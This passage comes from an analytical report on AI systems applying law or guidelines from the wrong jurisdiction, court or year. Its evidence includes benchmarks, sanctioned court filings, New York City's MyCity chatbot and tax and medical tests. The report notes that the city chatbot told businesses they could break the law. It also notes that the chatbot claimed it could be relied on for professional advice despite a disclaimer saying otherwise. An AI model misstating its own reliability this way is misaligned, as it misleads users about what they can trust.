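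The tools also made mistakes about the ranking of courts. Westlaw's tool stated that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed a US Supreme Court decision on federal law, which no state court can do. In another answer, it gave the view from a Ninth Circuit panel decision that a larger group of the circuit's judges had overruled. Lexis+ AI made settled law look unsettled by setting older lower-court decisions against a recent, controlling Eleventh Circuit ruling.

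Some of Westlaw's errors were especially hard to check because the tool stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software wrote its answer first, then added citations, leaving out any case that Westlaw had marked as bad law. If so, a feature meant to keep such cases out of the answer removed the citation that would have exposed the error.

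The paper illustrates these errors with twenty examples but does not count how often each type occurred.

### A deadline that may limit the court's power

One of the errors concerned Bankruptcy Rule 4007, which sets deadlines for creditors who want a court to rule that bankruptcy does not cancel a particular debt. If such a deadline is *jurisdictional*, it limits the court's power, and the court must reject a late complaint even if nobody objects. If it is not jurisdictional, the debtor must object in time or lose the right to object.

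Westlaw's tool cited a paragraph of Rule 4007 as making the rule's deadlines jurisdictional, but the rule has no such paragraph. The deadlines are probably not jurisdictional, because the Supreme Court held in *Kontrick v. Ryan* (2004) that deadlines under a related rule are not. A debtor who trusted the answer might not object to a late complaint, expecting the court to reject it anyway, and so lose a good defense.

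Magesh and colleagues classify the answer as a fabrication, but the claim seems to have come from a real 1996 bankruptcy court decision that the tool had retrieved. If so, the tool presented one court's outdated view as the text of a national rule.

A model could not avoid such errors just by learning that bankruptcy deadlines are not jurisdictional. Taranukhin and Shwartz include a test question on Rule 8002, which sets the deadline for appealing a bankruptcy ruling. In their preferred answer, whether this deadline is jurisdictional depends on the governing statute and the circuit's case law.

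### Diversity jurisdiction in *LegalBench*

Models can also get procedure wrong when they are given the correct rule. *LegalBench* (Guha, Nyarko and colleagues, 2023), a collection of 162 legal reasoning tasks, tests whether models can decide if a federal court has diversity jurisdiction under a stated rule. No plaintiff may be a citizen of the same state as any defendant, and the amount at stake must exceed $75,000. A plaintiff may add up separate claims against one defendant, but two plaintiffs may not combine theirs. If Noah and Elijah each sue Theodore for $57,000 on one claim and $16,000 on another, the court has no jurisdiction, because each claims only $73,000.

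Guha and colleagues say first-year law students should get all of these questions right. But GPT-3.5 wrote that a plaintiff from Nebraska and a defendant from Washington were not diverse "because Sophia and Ava are both from different states", when being from different states is what makes them diverse. Its conclusion was still right, because the claim was for only $34,000 and diversity jurisdiction requires more than $75,000. Some answers in the study treated $50,000 as more than $75,000.

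The models are long obsolete, and they misapplied the right rule instead of using another court's, so these errors aren't conflation. But the errors show why a wrong answer about procedure is weak evidence of conflation unless the tester also checks that the model can apply the rule.

### Choosing between two states' laws

In the clearest recent test of conflation between courts, Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, gave language models a choice-of-law case that Klerman and Spamann had earlier given to 61 US federal judges. A woman is severely injured in a car driven by her friend, and a court values her pain and other non-economic losses at $750,000. Kansas law caps such damages at $250,000, while Nebraska law has no cap. The judge must decide which state's law applies.

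The case is in federal court in either Wyoming or South Dakota, and the judge must use that state's method of choosing which law applies. Wyoming applies the law of the place where the accident happened. South Dakota applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which the experiment treats as the state where both people lived. In every version, the accident happened in one of the two states and both people lived in the other, so moving the case from Wyoming to South Dakota reverses the correct answer.

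Each model received the facts, both sides' arguments and the full text of every source they cited. The researchers gave GPT-5 each of eight versions of the case 25 times, for a total of 200 runs.

| Decision-maker | Chose the correct law (%) |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 100 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92 |
| GPT-4o | 90 |
| o4-mini | 79 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75 |
| Federal judges | 52 |
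| GPT-4.1 | 50 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50 |

GPT-4.1 was right in every South Dakota case and wrong in every Wyoming case, which gave it a score of 50%, about what guessing would produce. It always chose the state where the two people had lived, whichever court was hearing the case. This is a very clear example of conflation, since the model had been given Wyoming's rule. Llama 4 Scout also scored 50% but made different errors. It tended to avoid the damages cap, as many of the judges did.

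Posner and Saran analyzed 21 wrong decisions by GPT-4o in South Dakota cases where both people had lived in Kansas. In 12 of them, GPT-4o treated the two as residents of different states because the driver had moved after the accident, although the test depends on where they lived when it happened. Nine of the 17 judges who got this version wrong made the same mistake. Six of GPT-4o's wrong decisions also mentioned a Hawaii ruling that one side had cited, but none of those judges mentioned it.

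The perfect scores show that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro can keep two states' methods apart when the documents explain them. They don't show whether the models would do so from memory, or for a user who doesn't realize that the choice of court matters. The documents were also out of date, because the Kansas Supreme Court struck down the damages cap in 2019. Given the documents and asked whether Kansas had a cap, GPT-5 answered yes every time. That was correct for the experiment, but it would mislead someone asking about Kansas law today.

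The comparison with judges probably makes the models look better than they should, because some of the judges marked wrong may have applied South Dakota's standard reasonably. Posner and Saran doubt that the standard has only one right answer, since it lets a judge weigh several connections to each state. Under Wyoming's simpler rule, 10 of 13 judges chose the expected law, compared with 22 of 48 under South Dakota's standard.

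### Why procedural conflation is hard to score

*CrossLex* tests whether models keep the laws of different places apart, and *TALD-Bench* does the same for dates. No published benchmark appears to do this for the stages of a case, and Posner and Saran's experiment covers only one question in two courts. The type of proceeding is therefore the least measured of the three parts of scope.

Some recent tests come close to measuring how often models make procedural errors. Liu and colleagues had a language model plant errors in sentences from legal documents, for instance by changing the standard of review or reversing the burden of proof. Their benchmark measures whether a checker notices such errors, not how often models make them. *Ready Jurist One* (2025) has AI agents act out Chinese court hearings and scores how well they follow procedure, but the score depends on whether they complete every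 required step. An agent could complete them all while applying the wrong standard of proof.

*Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) includes cases that a later court *distinguished*, meaning it explained that they did not apply because their facts or legal posture differed. Several models wrongly rejected valid citations in such passages. The result concerns the status of a source, but it doesn't separate procedural differences from factual ones.

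A statement about procedure can be true in general and wrong for the user. "The plaintiff needs evidence of discrimination" is correct at summary judgment but not when she files her complaint. If the question doesn't give the stage, a grader can't tell whether the answer is right. Checking citations may not help, because one appellate opinion can describe the trial standard, the appellate standard and both sides' arguments, so a model can quote it accurately and still give the wrong standard.

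Grading only the outcome misses other errors, since a strong claim often succeeds under either standard and a hopeless one fails under both. A grader therefore has to read the reasoning. Magesh and colleagues did this by hand because they thought the language models of the time couldn't tell a holding from a judge's passing remark. They also found that what made an answer wrong was often outside the document it cited, for example in a later case. Current models may be better graders, but they would still need to find that later case.

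Taranukhin and Shwartz estimate that grading a set of 250 questions would take 125 to 250 hours of expert time, and they expect graders to agree less about procedural posture than about whether a source exists. They also predict that existing scores miss many errors about deadlines, burdens of proof and standards of review, but they have not yet tested this on real systems.

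## Court filings that cite the wrong law

Unlike benchmarks, which use questions researchers chose, court orders record errors that lawyers and litigants relied on. Judges rarely reproduce the prompt or name the model, though, so an order usually shows what was wrong with a filing but not how an AI tool produced the error.

### Colombian law in a Spanish complaint

In June 2024 the High Court of Justice of Navarre, in northern Spain, refused to admit a criminal complaint. The lawyer who filed it had quoted article 454B of "the Penal Code", which punishes anyone who hides, alters or destroys evidence to keep it out of an investigation or trial. He added that the criminal chamber of Spain's Supreme Court described the offense in those terms.

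The article cited in the complaint is real, but it comes from Colombia's Penal Code. The court's *Auto 2/2024* (Sánchez Siscart, 2024) explained that the provision is not in Spain's code and that Spain's Supreme Court has never interpreted it. The complaint therefore combined conflation with fabrication, because it presented the genuine text of a Colombian offense as Spanish law and cited a Supreme Court interpretation that does not exist.

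The lawyer blamed his office's poor handling of "ChatGPT 3" for the Colombian article. His explanation, as the court summarizes it, doesn't mention the Supreme Court, so he may have added the reference to it himself because he assumed the article was Spanish. The court doesn't reproduce his prompt. If he wrote in Spanish without naming a country, ChatGPT may have defaulted to Colombian law, much as models often default to US law when a question is in English. If he did name Spain, ChatGPT gave him Colombian law anyway.

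The judges found the error themselves, and Sánchez Siscart wrote that no legal professional could fail to notice it. That is probably true of this quotation, because it includes an article number and refers to a "Code of Criminal Procedure", which is not the name of Spain's statute on the subject. A paraphrase of the Colombian rule with no article number would have been much harder to recognize.

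Spanish law allowed a fine of 180 to 6,000 euros for bad faith. The court considered a fine because of the foreign provision, the language of the complaint, and the lawyer's reliance on rulings that nobody had appealed at the time to support his accusations. He apologized within a week of the June ruling. In September the court closed the matter without a sanction, citing the apology and the novelty of the problem, but warned that careless use of such tools could be a clear example of bad faith.

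### Time limits and bankruptcy in *Mata v. Avianca*

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in February 2022, saying that a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight from El Salvador to New York. Avianca argued that he had sued too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel that gives passengers two years to sue. His lawyers' response relied on cases that ChatGPT had invented. Avianca replied that they had cited no existing authority showing that bankruptcy law paused the two-year limit or that New York's time limit applied instead.

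The court held that the treaty's time limit displaces state limits and that bankruptcy does not extend it. New York's limit would have helped Mata, because the state normally allows three years for personal injury suits. His flight was in August 2019, according to LexPlug's *Mata v. Avianca, Inc*, a summary for law students. Using New York's limit would be a clear case of conflation, but the chatbot may not have been responsible for it. The prompts that Castel describes in his sanctions order of June 2023, *Mata v. Avianca*, all concern bankruptcy.

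ChatGPT did make a different mistake about scope, treating an international rule as if each country had its own. In his first prompt, Mata's lawyer Steven Schwartz asked it to argue that the airline's bankruptcy paused the treaty's time limit. ChatGPT replied that the answer depended on the law of the country where the suit was filed. Castel notes that courts have generally read the treaty as setting a uniform limit across the countries that signed it.

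The invented decisions contain stranger mixtures. In one of them, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, the passenger files for bankruptcy under Chapter 7 of the US code, which provides for liquidation, but the decision later refers without explanation to his case under Chapter 13, which provides for a repayment plan. The airline files for bankruptcy in China, which also puts the lawsuit on hold. Castel called the legal analysis "gibberish".

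*Petersen v. Iran Air* is supposedly a ruling by the federal trial court in Washington, D.C., but it discusses the powers of "the state courts of Washington", an apparent confusion of the city with the state. *Miller v. United Airlines* applies the Warsaw Convention, an older treaty on international flights, to a real crash on a domestic flight from Denver to Colorado Springs. *Varghese* also cites some real decisions, including one from the Third Circuit that it attributes to the Second. That decision does not discuss the point *Varghese* cites it for.

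These mixtures resemble blending, but they are weak evidence that ChatGPT would have mixed up the law when answering an ordinary legal question, for example by telling a bankrupt person to follow Chapter 13 procedure in a Chapter 7 case. Schwartz asked it to argue one side and then repeatedly demanded supporting cases, when apparently none existed. It responded with fake opinions that combined plausible legal material in the form of a judgment.

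Mata's lawyers also seem to have confused state and federal procedure independently of AI. They filed their response as an "affirmation", a New York state court document, when the federal court's rules required a memorandum of law. Schwartz had practiced only in state court. Even when a lawyer has admitted using a chatbot, a wrong-court error in a filing can easily be the lawyer's own.

### Cases attributed to the wrong court in *Coomer v. Lindell*

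Eric Coomer, a former employee of the voting-machine company Dominion, sued Mike Lindell and his company My Pillow for defamation in federal court in Colorado. In April 2025, Wang identified nearly thirty defective citations in one of the defense's briefs (*Coomer v. Lindell*, 2025). Some were misquotations, some were to cases that did not exist, and others involved real cases from the wrong court.

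The brief cited *Ginter v. Northwestern Mutual*, a 1984 decision by a federal trial court in Kentucky, as a decision of the federal court in Colorado. The error made the case look local, but even a real Colorado decision would not have been binding, because one federal trial judge's ruling does not bind another, even in the same district. Wang also found false statements about whether cases came from the Tenth Circuit, which matter more because federal judges in Colorado have to follow that court's precedent.

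The defense brief cited *Perkins v. Federal Fruit & Produce* as a 2019 Tenth Circuit ruling that approved the use of evidence about a person's earlier emotional difficulties. No such ruling exists. The real *Perkins* is a 2013 decision by the federal trial court in Colorado, and the Tenth Circuit dismissed the appeal. The volume and page number in the brief lead to a Ninth Circuit case about fraud against the government. A careless checker who searched only for the name would find the real Colorado case and might be reassured.

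Christopher Kachouroff, the lead defense lawyer, admitted running a draft through AI and not checking the citations afterward. He and his colleague Jennifer DeMaster then said they had filed the wrong draft. In a July ruling, Wang (2025) found that the version they had exchanged as final contained the same errors, including the Colorado label on *Ginter*. She fined them $3,000 each.

The defense made a similar mistake after the trial. A brief for FrankSpeech, another defendant, stated that the Tenth Circuit had recognized in *Capital Solutions v. Konica Minolta* that a jury's decision on punitive damages was entitled to finality. A federal trial court in Kansas had decided that case, and nobody had appealed it. *Possible $5K Sanctions for Repeated Mis-Citation in Coomer v. Lindell* (2026), a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, quotes Wang's response. She pointed out that the citation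 itself showed the error, because it referred to the Federal Supplement, which publishes trial-court decisions.

The brief also applied *Capital Solutions* to the wrong stage of a case. Under a Kansas statute, the jury decided whether to award punitive damages and the judge decided the amount. Before trial, the Kansas court held that the plaintiff was entitled to have the jury decide the amount as well. It did not address whether a judge could change an award after trial, which was the question in *Coomer*.

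This is one of the clearest examples of a real ruling used outside its scope, but it can't be counted as an AI error because Wang did not decide whether the lawyers had used AI this time. She wrote that they had a duty to check their authorities "regardless of whether generative artificial intelligence was used or not", and later imposed a further $5,000 sanction, as Reason's *$5K Sanctions for Repeated Mis-Citation in Coomer v. Lindell* reports.

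### Repealed laws and overturned cases

Readers can use Charlotin's labels to find filings that relied on outdated law. The Georgia Court of Appeals dealt with one such filing in *Tolbert v. State* in January 2026. Charlotin lists an overturned case, false quotations and a misrepresented case, but no invented cases. The court still referred the lawyer to the state bar and required further training.

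Courts were more lenient with self-represented litigants who cited overturned cases. A federal court in Oregon gave a warning in *Berg v. Wondra*, as did the Kansas Court of Appeals in *Riverchase v. Goldwyn*. Charlotin counts two overturned cases in the first filing and one in the second. Both filings also cited invented cases.

Two entries from November 2025 involve repealed legislation. In Quebec, a self-represented person in a dispute with the minister responsible for social assistance relied on a repealed law and also misquoted and misdescribed legislation. Charlotin records no penalty. In *Lewis v. Eagle County*, a Colorado lawyer had to pay a $3,000 fine and $25,000 in costs. His filing cited one repealed law, but it also contained four invented cases and four misrepresented ones, so the repealed law probably had little effect on the amount.

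The entries for these five filings don't give the date of the change or name the model, so readers can't tell whether the model could have learned of the change in training.

Citations to law from the wrong jurisdiction have no label of their own. Some probably appear under "misrepresented", but that label also covers real cases that do not support the lawyer's point in any jurisdiction. In October 2025, for example, the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado (2025) complained of filings that attributed legal principles to decisions in which those principles were "entirely absent".

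### Counting the errors in Charlotin's database

By October 10, 2026, the database contained 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them from the US, according to Vaquill, a company that sells legal data. Langham (2026) notes in an article for Maryland's bar association that most involve invented cases.

The table covers 50 consecutive entries, dated November 4 to 17, 2025, from an April 2026 copy of the database. The totals come from counting the labels in Charlotin's entries and are not his own figures. An entry can have several labels, and one of the 50 has none.

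| Label | Entries | Entries that also involve fabricated material |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fabricated | 39 | – |
| Misrepresented | 21 | 16 |
| False quotes | 15 | 7 |
| Outdated advice | 2 | 1 |

Fabrication appears in about twenty times as many entries as outdated law. Two weeks of decisions are not a random sample, and only two entries involve outdated law, so the ratio could easily be very different in another month.

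The last column shows that 16 of the 21 entries with misrepresented material also involve something invented. Only two of the 50, one from Germany and one from New York, have "misrepresented" as their sole label. Careless filings may contain every kind of error, or a judge who finds an invented case may then read the other citations closely and find problems that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. The database can't separate these explanations, but if the second is right, the database misses many filings whose only fault is a real authority used wrongly.

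### Why sanctions are a poor measure

An opponent can expose an invented case by searching for it, but she can expose a real rule from the wrong state only if she knows or looks up the right one. MPR News (2025) reports Charlotin's view that errors are harder to spot when the case and citation are correct but the case does not support the argument. An error can be even harder to spot when the cited source does support the rule but the rule is from the wrong state.

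Suppose lawyers file equal numbers of briefs that cite invented cases and briefs that apply real rules in the wrong jurisdiction or context. If opponents and judges catch half of the invented cases and one in twenty of the misapplied rules, the public record will show ten times as many invented cases. These detection rates are hypothetical, since nobody has measured the real ones, but they show how a large gap could appear in the database even if both errors were equally common.

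Even when someone notices that a filing cites the wrong law, the record may not show that AI was involved. If the other side cites the correct statute and the judge applies it, the decision records an ordinary losing argument. When someone follows a chatbot's advice outside court, there is usually no court decision. A tenant who relies on another state's deadline and misses her own may never sue. A UNC Law Library author similarly says of AI errors in general that the public sees only those that someone caught and a court reported.

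The legal standard for sanctions also excludes many wrong statements of law. Castel quotes an earlier ruling that "merely incorrect legal statements are not sanctionable" under the federal rule he was applying. A lawyer breaks the rule by making an argument with no chance of success or by failing to make a reasonable inquiry before signing. Someone who checks a real case and wrongly concludes that it applies in her state may not deserve a fine, while an invented case is much stronger evidence that nobody checked.

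Penalties depend heavily on how the lawyer responds after the error. Castel wrote that the record would have looked "quite different" if Mata's lawyers had admitted the problem early, and he fined them $5,000 after finding that they had acted in bad faith. The lawyer in Navarre apologized quickly and paid nothing. Because the lawyers responded so differently, the two results are very weak evidence about whether citing a foreign statute is a less serious error than citing a fake case.

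A lawyer can make bad research harder to detect by removing the fake citations. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a federal court in Oregon found that the lawyers had deleted fake cases but left the statements of law those cases were supposed to support. Vaquill reports that the court called this a cover-up. If such a statement came from another jurisdiction, the deletion would remove the most obvious reason to check it.

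Vaquill found that only 116 of the 587 US entries involving lawyers record a professional sanction. Just 117 name an AI tool, so the database is of little use for comparing models or telling whether newer ones make fewer errors.

New court rules may reinforce the focus on citations. UNC Law Library reports that in May 2026 Florida's Supreme Court began requiring filers to verify that legal authorities "exist and are accurately cited". An accurate citation to a Georgia statute would seem to satisfy that wording even if the lawyer had used it to answer a question of Florida law. Software that checks citations has the same weakness. Barrister Magazine's *AI Hallucinations and the Discipline of Legal Authority* supports using such tools to catch obvious fabrications but describes the most troubling errors as subtle and superficially sound.

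### Guidance for judges in England and Wales

The UK Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (October 2025) warns judges in England and Wales that chatbots' "view" of the law is "often based heavily on US and historic law". It adds that although some tools purport to distinguish this from the law of England and Wales, an answer presented as English law may not be English law.

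The guidance includes no test results or examples, so it is evidence of the judiciary's concern, not of how often the error happens. It attributes the problem to training on internet material, which is plausible but also untested there. The concern matches what Linklaters and Allens found in Australia, where models' answers included law from larger jurisdictions.

The UK Judiciary lists signs that someone may have used AI to write a submission, including American spelling, references to overseas cases, unfamiliar citations and two parties relying on different bodies of case law for the same issue. None of these proves an error, since a lawyer may properly cite a foreign decision as persuasive authority.

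Most of the signs on the list are more useful for spotting American law than outdated English law. A submission based on a repealed English statute could have English spelling, familiar case names and genuine citations. Another listed sign is a conflict with the judge's general understanding of the subject, which she might notice, but only if she already knows that the law has changed.

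## Tax, medicine and city rules

Evidence of similar errors about tax, medicine and city rules comes mainly from journalists, consumer groups, auditors and medical researchers. Much of it consists of single answers, which show that an error can happen but not how often.

### New York City's business chatbot

In October 2023, New York City launched an AI chatbot for business owners on its MyCity website. The NYC Mayor's Office said in *Mayor Adams Releases First-of-Its-Kind Plan* (2023) that the chatbot would give owners trusted information from more than 2,000 city web pages. Five months later, reporters found that it was advising businesses to break the law.

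The table lists nine of its wrong answers, taken from The Markup's *Businesses Are Being Told to Break the Law* (2026), a repost of the outlet's March 2024 investigation, and from Associated Press tests that Offenhartz (2024) reported in *New York City's AI chatbot*. Neither report sorted the answers by whether they would have been right elsewhere, so the last column is based on federal and state law as it stood in 2024.

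| Chatbot's answer | Rule in New York City | Elsewhere in the US |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A restaurant may refuse cash | Businesses must accept cash | Legal in most states |
| A landlord may refuse tenants with housing vouchers | Illegal, except in some small buildings | Legal in many states |
| A landlord may charge any rent | Rent stabilization limits the rent of many apartments | True in most states |
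| No rule requires employers to tell staff about schedule changes | Some employers must give notice | True in most states |
| An employer may fire a worker who refuses to cut their dreadlocks | Illegal | Legal in some states |
| Businesses need not compost | Some must | True in most places |
| An employer may take workers' tips | Illegal | Illegal nationwide |
| A funeral home may conceal its prices | Illegal | Illegal nationwide |
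| An employer may fire a worker for complaining of sexual harassment | Illegal | Illegal nationwide for employers with 15 or more workers |

The first six answers would have been right in at least some other states, so they count as conflation. The chatbot said that no regulation in New York City required businesses to accept cash, but the city council had passed a law requiring it in 2020 to protect customers without bank accounts. No federal law requires shops to take cash, and most states leave the choice to the business.

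The answer about cash was also correct in New York before the 2020 law, so it could equally be outdated. The answer about vouchers could be outdated too, since Quartz reports that discriminating by source of income has been illegal in the city since 2008.

The chatbot probably wasn't drawing on another state's law. All nine answers tell a business that it is free to do something. A system that found no city rule and answered as if none existed would give all nine, and six would match other states' law because those states don't regulate the matter. A chatbot that applied general US law without the city's exceptions should have got tips, funeral prices and harassment right.

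Mayor Eric Adams kept the chatbot online. The city added a warning not to use its answers as legal or professional advice, according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence* (2024). When a reporter then asked the chatbot whether she could use it for professional business advice, it answered yes.

In March 2025 the city extended the chatbot to general government services. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025), published that December, found that the chatbot still gave inconsistent answers to identical questions. Users asked more than 2,200 questions in July and August 2025 but rated only 70 answers, 50 of them negatively. The city claimed over 95% accuracy. The auditors estimated between 84.8% and 92.7% for August, based on the number of questions asked. Neither figure measures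 how many wrong answers stated a rule that applies elsewhere.

Adams's successor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" in January 2026 and planned to close it to save money, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). The city had taken it down by February 4.

### Tax thresholds and tax years

Tax rules are mostly statutes. Like other law, they apply only in certain places and periods, and many of the amounts change every year. Government auditors have tested tax chatbots, but their findings don't identify answers from the wrong country or year. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration's *Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications* (2026) examined a chatbot run by the US tax agency, the IRS. The report found 29 responses and 44 keywords or questions for which the chatbot gave too little information or failed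 to recognize what the user had typed. The chatbot gives preprogrammed replies, so it can't blend two rules by itself, although a reply could go out of date.

Canada's Auditor General found that the national tax agency's chatbot answered two of six questions correctly, while public AI tools got five of six right. She told a parliamentary committee that the agency had given its chatbot only general information on personal income tax, according to a transcript on openparliament.ca. That suggests the chatbot's errors came more from missing knowledge than from conflation.

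Which?, a British consumer organization, found clearer examples in 2026 when it put 15 personal finance questions to the free versions of five AI tools. Asked how to calculate capital gains tax, Microsoft's Copilot and Google's AI Overviews gave rates that had not applied since October 2024. On October 30 of that year, the UK raised the rates on shares and most other assets from 10% and 20% to 18% and 24%. The change came partway through a tax year, so a person completing a return for that year needs the old rates for shares sold in September and the new ones for shares sold in November.

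Like Wang and Suresh, Which? found a tendency to assume a US user, with answers generally centering on the US unless a question mentioned the UK. When asked about travel insurance for people with existing medical conditions, ChatGPT and Gemini said insurers look back 60 to 180 days, and ChatGPT cited US websites. British insurers generally ask about conditions from at least the past two to five years. A British traveler who relied on the shorter period might not mention a heart problem from a year earlier, and the insurer could then refuse her claim. Insurers set these periods in their own terms, so assuming the wrong country can cause errors about private contracts as well as law.

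Google objected that 15 questions are not a representative sample. OpenAI reported that its own tests with web search turned on gave different results. The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group, which publishes tax guidance for people in the UK who can't afford an adviser, shares the concern about American answers. Its *Using apps, AI and online tax tools safely* advises taxpayers to check that an answer is based on UK and not US tax rules, but gives no examples.

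A wrong figure can come from the user's question rather than from another country or year. In September 2025 Which? asked six AI tools how to invest a "£25k annual ISA allowance" (*ChatGPT and Gemini among AI tools giving risky consumer advice*). An ISA is a tax-free savings account, and the real limit was £20,000. ChatGPT and Copilot gave advice without correcting the figure.

In the US, the evidence that chatbots apply outdated tax rules is mostly anecdotal. West Virginia University's *WVU expert details important considerations for taxpayers using AI for tax preparation* (2026) describes a single exchange in which Lauren Cooper, an accounting professor, asked ChatGPT whether she had to pay tax on tips. ChatGPT answered that tips were still taxable and that a federal exemption was only a proposal, but the One Big Beautiful Bill Act of 2025 had already created a deduction for certain tips.

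Woock, in *What AI Gets Right (and Very Wrong) About Taxes*, reports a somewhat larger test by NerdWallet, a personal finance company that earns money from advertising partners. Three testers each put seven questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity. The chatbots got nearly all the questions from an official tax quiz right but did worse on open-ended ones. For example, they suggested an expired electric-car credit and gave a standard deduction that was wrong by almost $3,000. Woock does not report the deduction they gave, but the figure may have come from an old tax year, since the 2022 deduction for a single person was $2,800 lower than the 2025 deduction.

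Some answers also told people to file in the wrong state. One chatbot confused the state where a fictional student attended college with the state where the student had worked over the summer, and another answer seemed to rely on the tester's network location. These errors were in the facts that determine which state's rules apply, which is a different problem from identifying the right state but applying another state's rules.

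None of these tests reports a question about a past tax year. Someone filing a late return for 2022 needs that year's deduction, and a chatbot with newer-law bias would give her the current one. Other tax errors have little to do with scope. When The New York Times gave four chatbots eight fictional tax situations, they missed the correct refund or bill by more than $2,000 on average, according to *A word to the wise* (2026), The Star's republication of the article. The article mainly describes trouble with calculations and forms.

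An error that matches another country's law can still have a local cause. In May 2026 LITRG tested GOV.UK Chat, a British government chatbot designed to draw only on the government's own guidance. LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) reports that, when asked, the chatbot said no capital gains tax would be due if someone gave a house to their sister. UK law generally treats such a gift as a sale at market value, so the giver may owe tax.

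The chatbot's answer would normally be right in the US, where making a gift does not trigger capital gains tax, or in the UK if the giver and recipient were married. The chatbot is supposed to use only British guidance, so the error more likely came from the UK rule for spouses, but LITRG did not trace its source.

### Guidelines from another country

Unlike a foreign statute, which has no force, a foreign medical guideline may still be good advice, because the evidence behind it often applies to patients in both countries. A clinic blood pressure reading of 134/84 counts as high under the main US guideline, which sets the threshold at 130/80, but not under the British one, which sets it at 140/90. A British patient given the American threshold has received the wrong country's standard, but many doctors would defend the advice.

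Local guidelines still matter, because countries differ in which drugs they license and pay for and which infections are common. Some medical rules, such as those on who may prescribe a drug, are also laws that apply only in the jurisdiction that made them. But following another country's guideline doesn't by itself make medical advice wrong, so a grader also has to judge whether the advice suits the patient and the health service.

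In one answer in Which?'s 2025 test, Meta AI advised against vaping as a way to quit smoking, although Britain's National Health Service recommends it. The advice resembles the official American position, since US regulators have not approved any e-cigarette as a quitting aid. The answer may reflect this conflict between national recommendations, but Which? does not report what Meta AI based it on.

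OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, covers two abilities that would help a model avoid such conflicts. It contains 5,000 health conversations, with grading criteria written by doctors. About 12% test context-seeking, which means asking for missing information that the answer depends on. About 22% concern global health, including whether the advice fits the treatments available locally and the diseases common there. The overall score combines these with skills such as recognizing emergencies, so a model can score well and still give advice that does not fit the patient's country.

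*Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* (2026) gives overall scores for two older models on 30 of the conversations, translated into five other languages. Both models scored lowest in English. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.44 in English and 0.69 in Korean, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.51 and 0.72. These scores are difficult to interpret. GPT-5.5 graded the English answers and medical experts graded the others, so the difference may come from the graders. The results also include no separate score for context-seeking or local fit.

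### Superseded medical evidence

*Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) tests whether models rely on old medical evidence. Its benchmark, MedChangeQA, contains 512 questions on which Cochrane, an organization that summarizes medical research, changed its conclusion in an updated review. In 2011, for example, Cochrane called for larger studies to establish whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary infections in children. In 2019 it concluded that they may help. For each question, models must judge from memory whether the evidence supports a treatment, refutes it or is insufficient.

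Depending on the model, 32% to 41% of answers matched the superseded conclusion. Vladika and colleagues infer that all eight models relied on outdated knowledge, but these percentages are weak evidence for that. Random guessing among the three possible answers would match the old conclusion about 33% of the time. The old conclusion was "not enough information" for 237 of the 512 questions, so a model can look outdated because it often gives that cautious answer. Always giving it would match 46% of the old conclusions, more than any of the eight models did.

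Vladika and colleagues suggest that models learn older findings better because the web mentions them more often. They could check this only for OLMo 2, whose training data is public. That data does mention older Cochrane reviews more often, but OLMo 2 was one of only two models that scored better against the new conclusions than the old ones. The models' written explanations are better evidence that models rely on old research. The researchers read many of these explanations and found that outdated references were the most common reason for a wrong answer. All eight models came out between 2023 and January 2025, so the results may not apply to current ones.

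A model can also mix old and new advice when given both. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, studied 1,709 revisions to clinical guidelines. For each revision, they gave 14 models the old recommendation and evidence from the updated guideline, then graded the recommendations the models produced. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, recognized 98.0% of the revisions but fully incorporated only 77.9%. The grader, GPT-5, judged 91.6% of Sol's answers clinically correct, so many of the incomplete ones were still acceptable.

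Most incomplete answers are probably not conflation. Zeng and colleagues break down the errors of a much smaller model, Qwen3-4B, which failed to incorporate the revision fully in 41.5% of its answers. Only 5.9% of its answers kept outdated content, and 4.5% combined old and new recommendations, the medical equivalent of blending. Other common errors included leaving out a condition or giving the wrong group of patients. Incomplete answers can still be serious. Two clinicians reviewed 300 of the answers, a sample that deliberately overrepresented failures, and judged 61 of the 144 incomplete ones clinically incorrect.

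Outdated content was more common when a revision changed the strength of a recommendation (10.7%) than when it added a new one (3.0%), perhaps because an addition leaves less old advice to repeat. Instructing Qwen3-4B to prioritize the revised evidence reduced outdated content in its answers from 5.9% to 4.3% and mixtures of old and new advice from 4.5% to 2.7%, but full incorporation of the new advice barely changed, from 58.5% to 59.3%.

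## Whether access to legal sources prevents conflation

Retrieval can let a model read the governing rule instead of recalling it, but this does not always prevent conflation. The commercial research tools in the Stanford study retrieved documents from legal databases and still relied on authority from the wrong court or jurisdiction. Retrieval can even cause the error, because an ordinary search does little to favor the governing rule over a similar one from another state or year.

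### Why a search can return the wrong rule

Many retrieval systems split the law into passages and convert each one into a long list of numbers, called an *embedding*, that represents its meaning. They convert the question in the same way and return the passages whose embeddings are closest to it. A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

sim(q, d) = (q · d) ÷ (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

Here q is the embedding of the question and d is the embedding of a passage. The formula has no term for where or when a passage applies, so place and period affect the score only as far as the wording reflects them.

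*Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (de Martim, 2026) gives an example from Brazil. Article 6 of the constitution lists social rights, and an amendment added housing in 2000. If someone asks whether the constitution included a right to housing in 1999, a search may well return the current text, because the old and new versions share most of their words and so have very similar embeddings. The model would then wrongly answer yes, based on a real provision.

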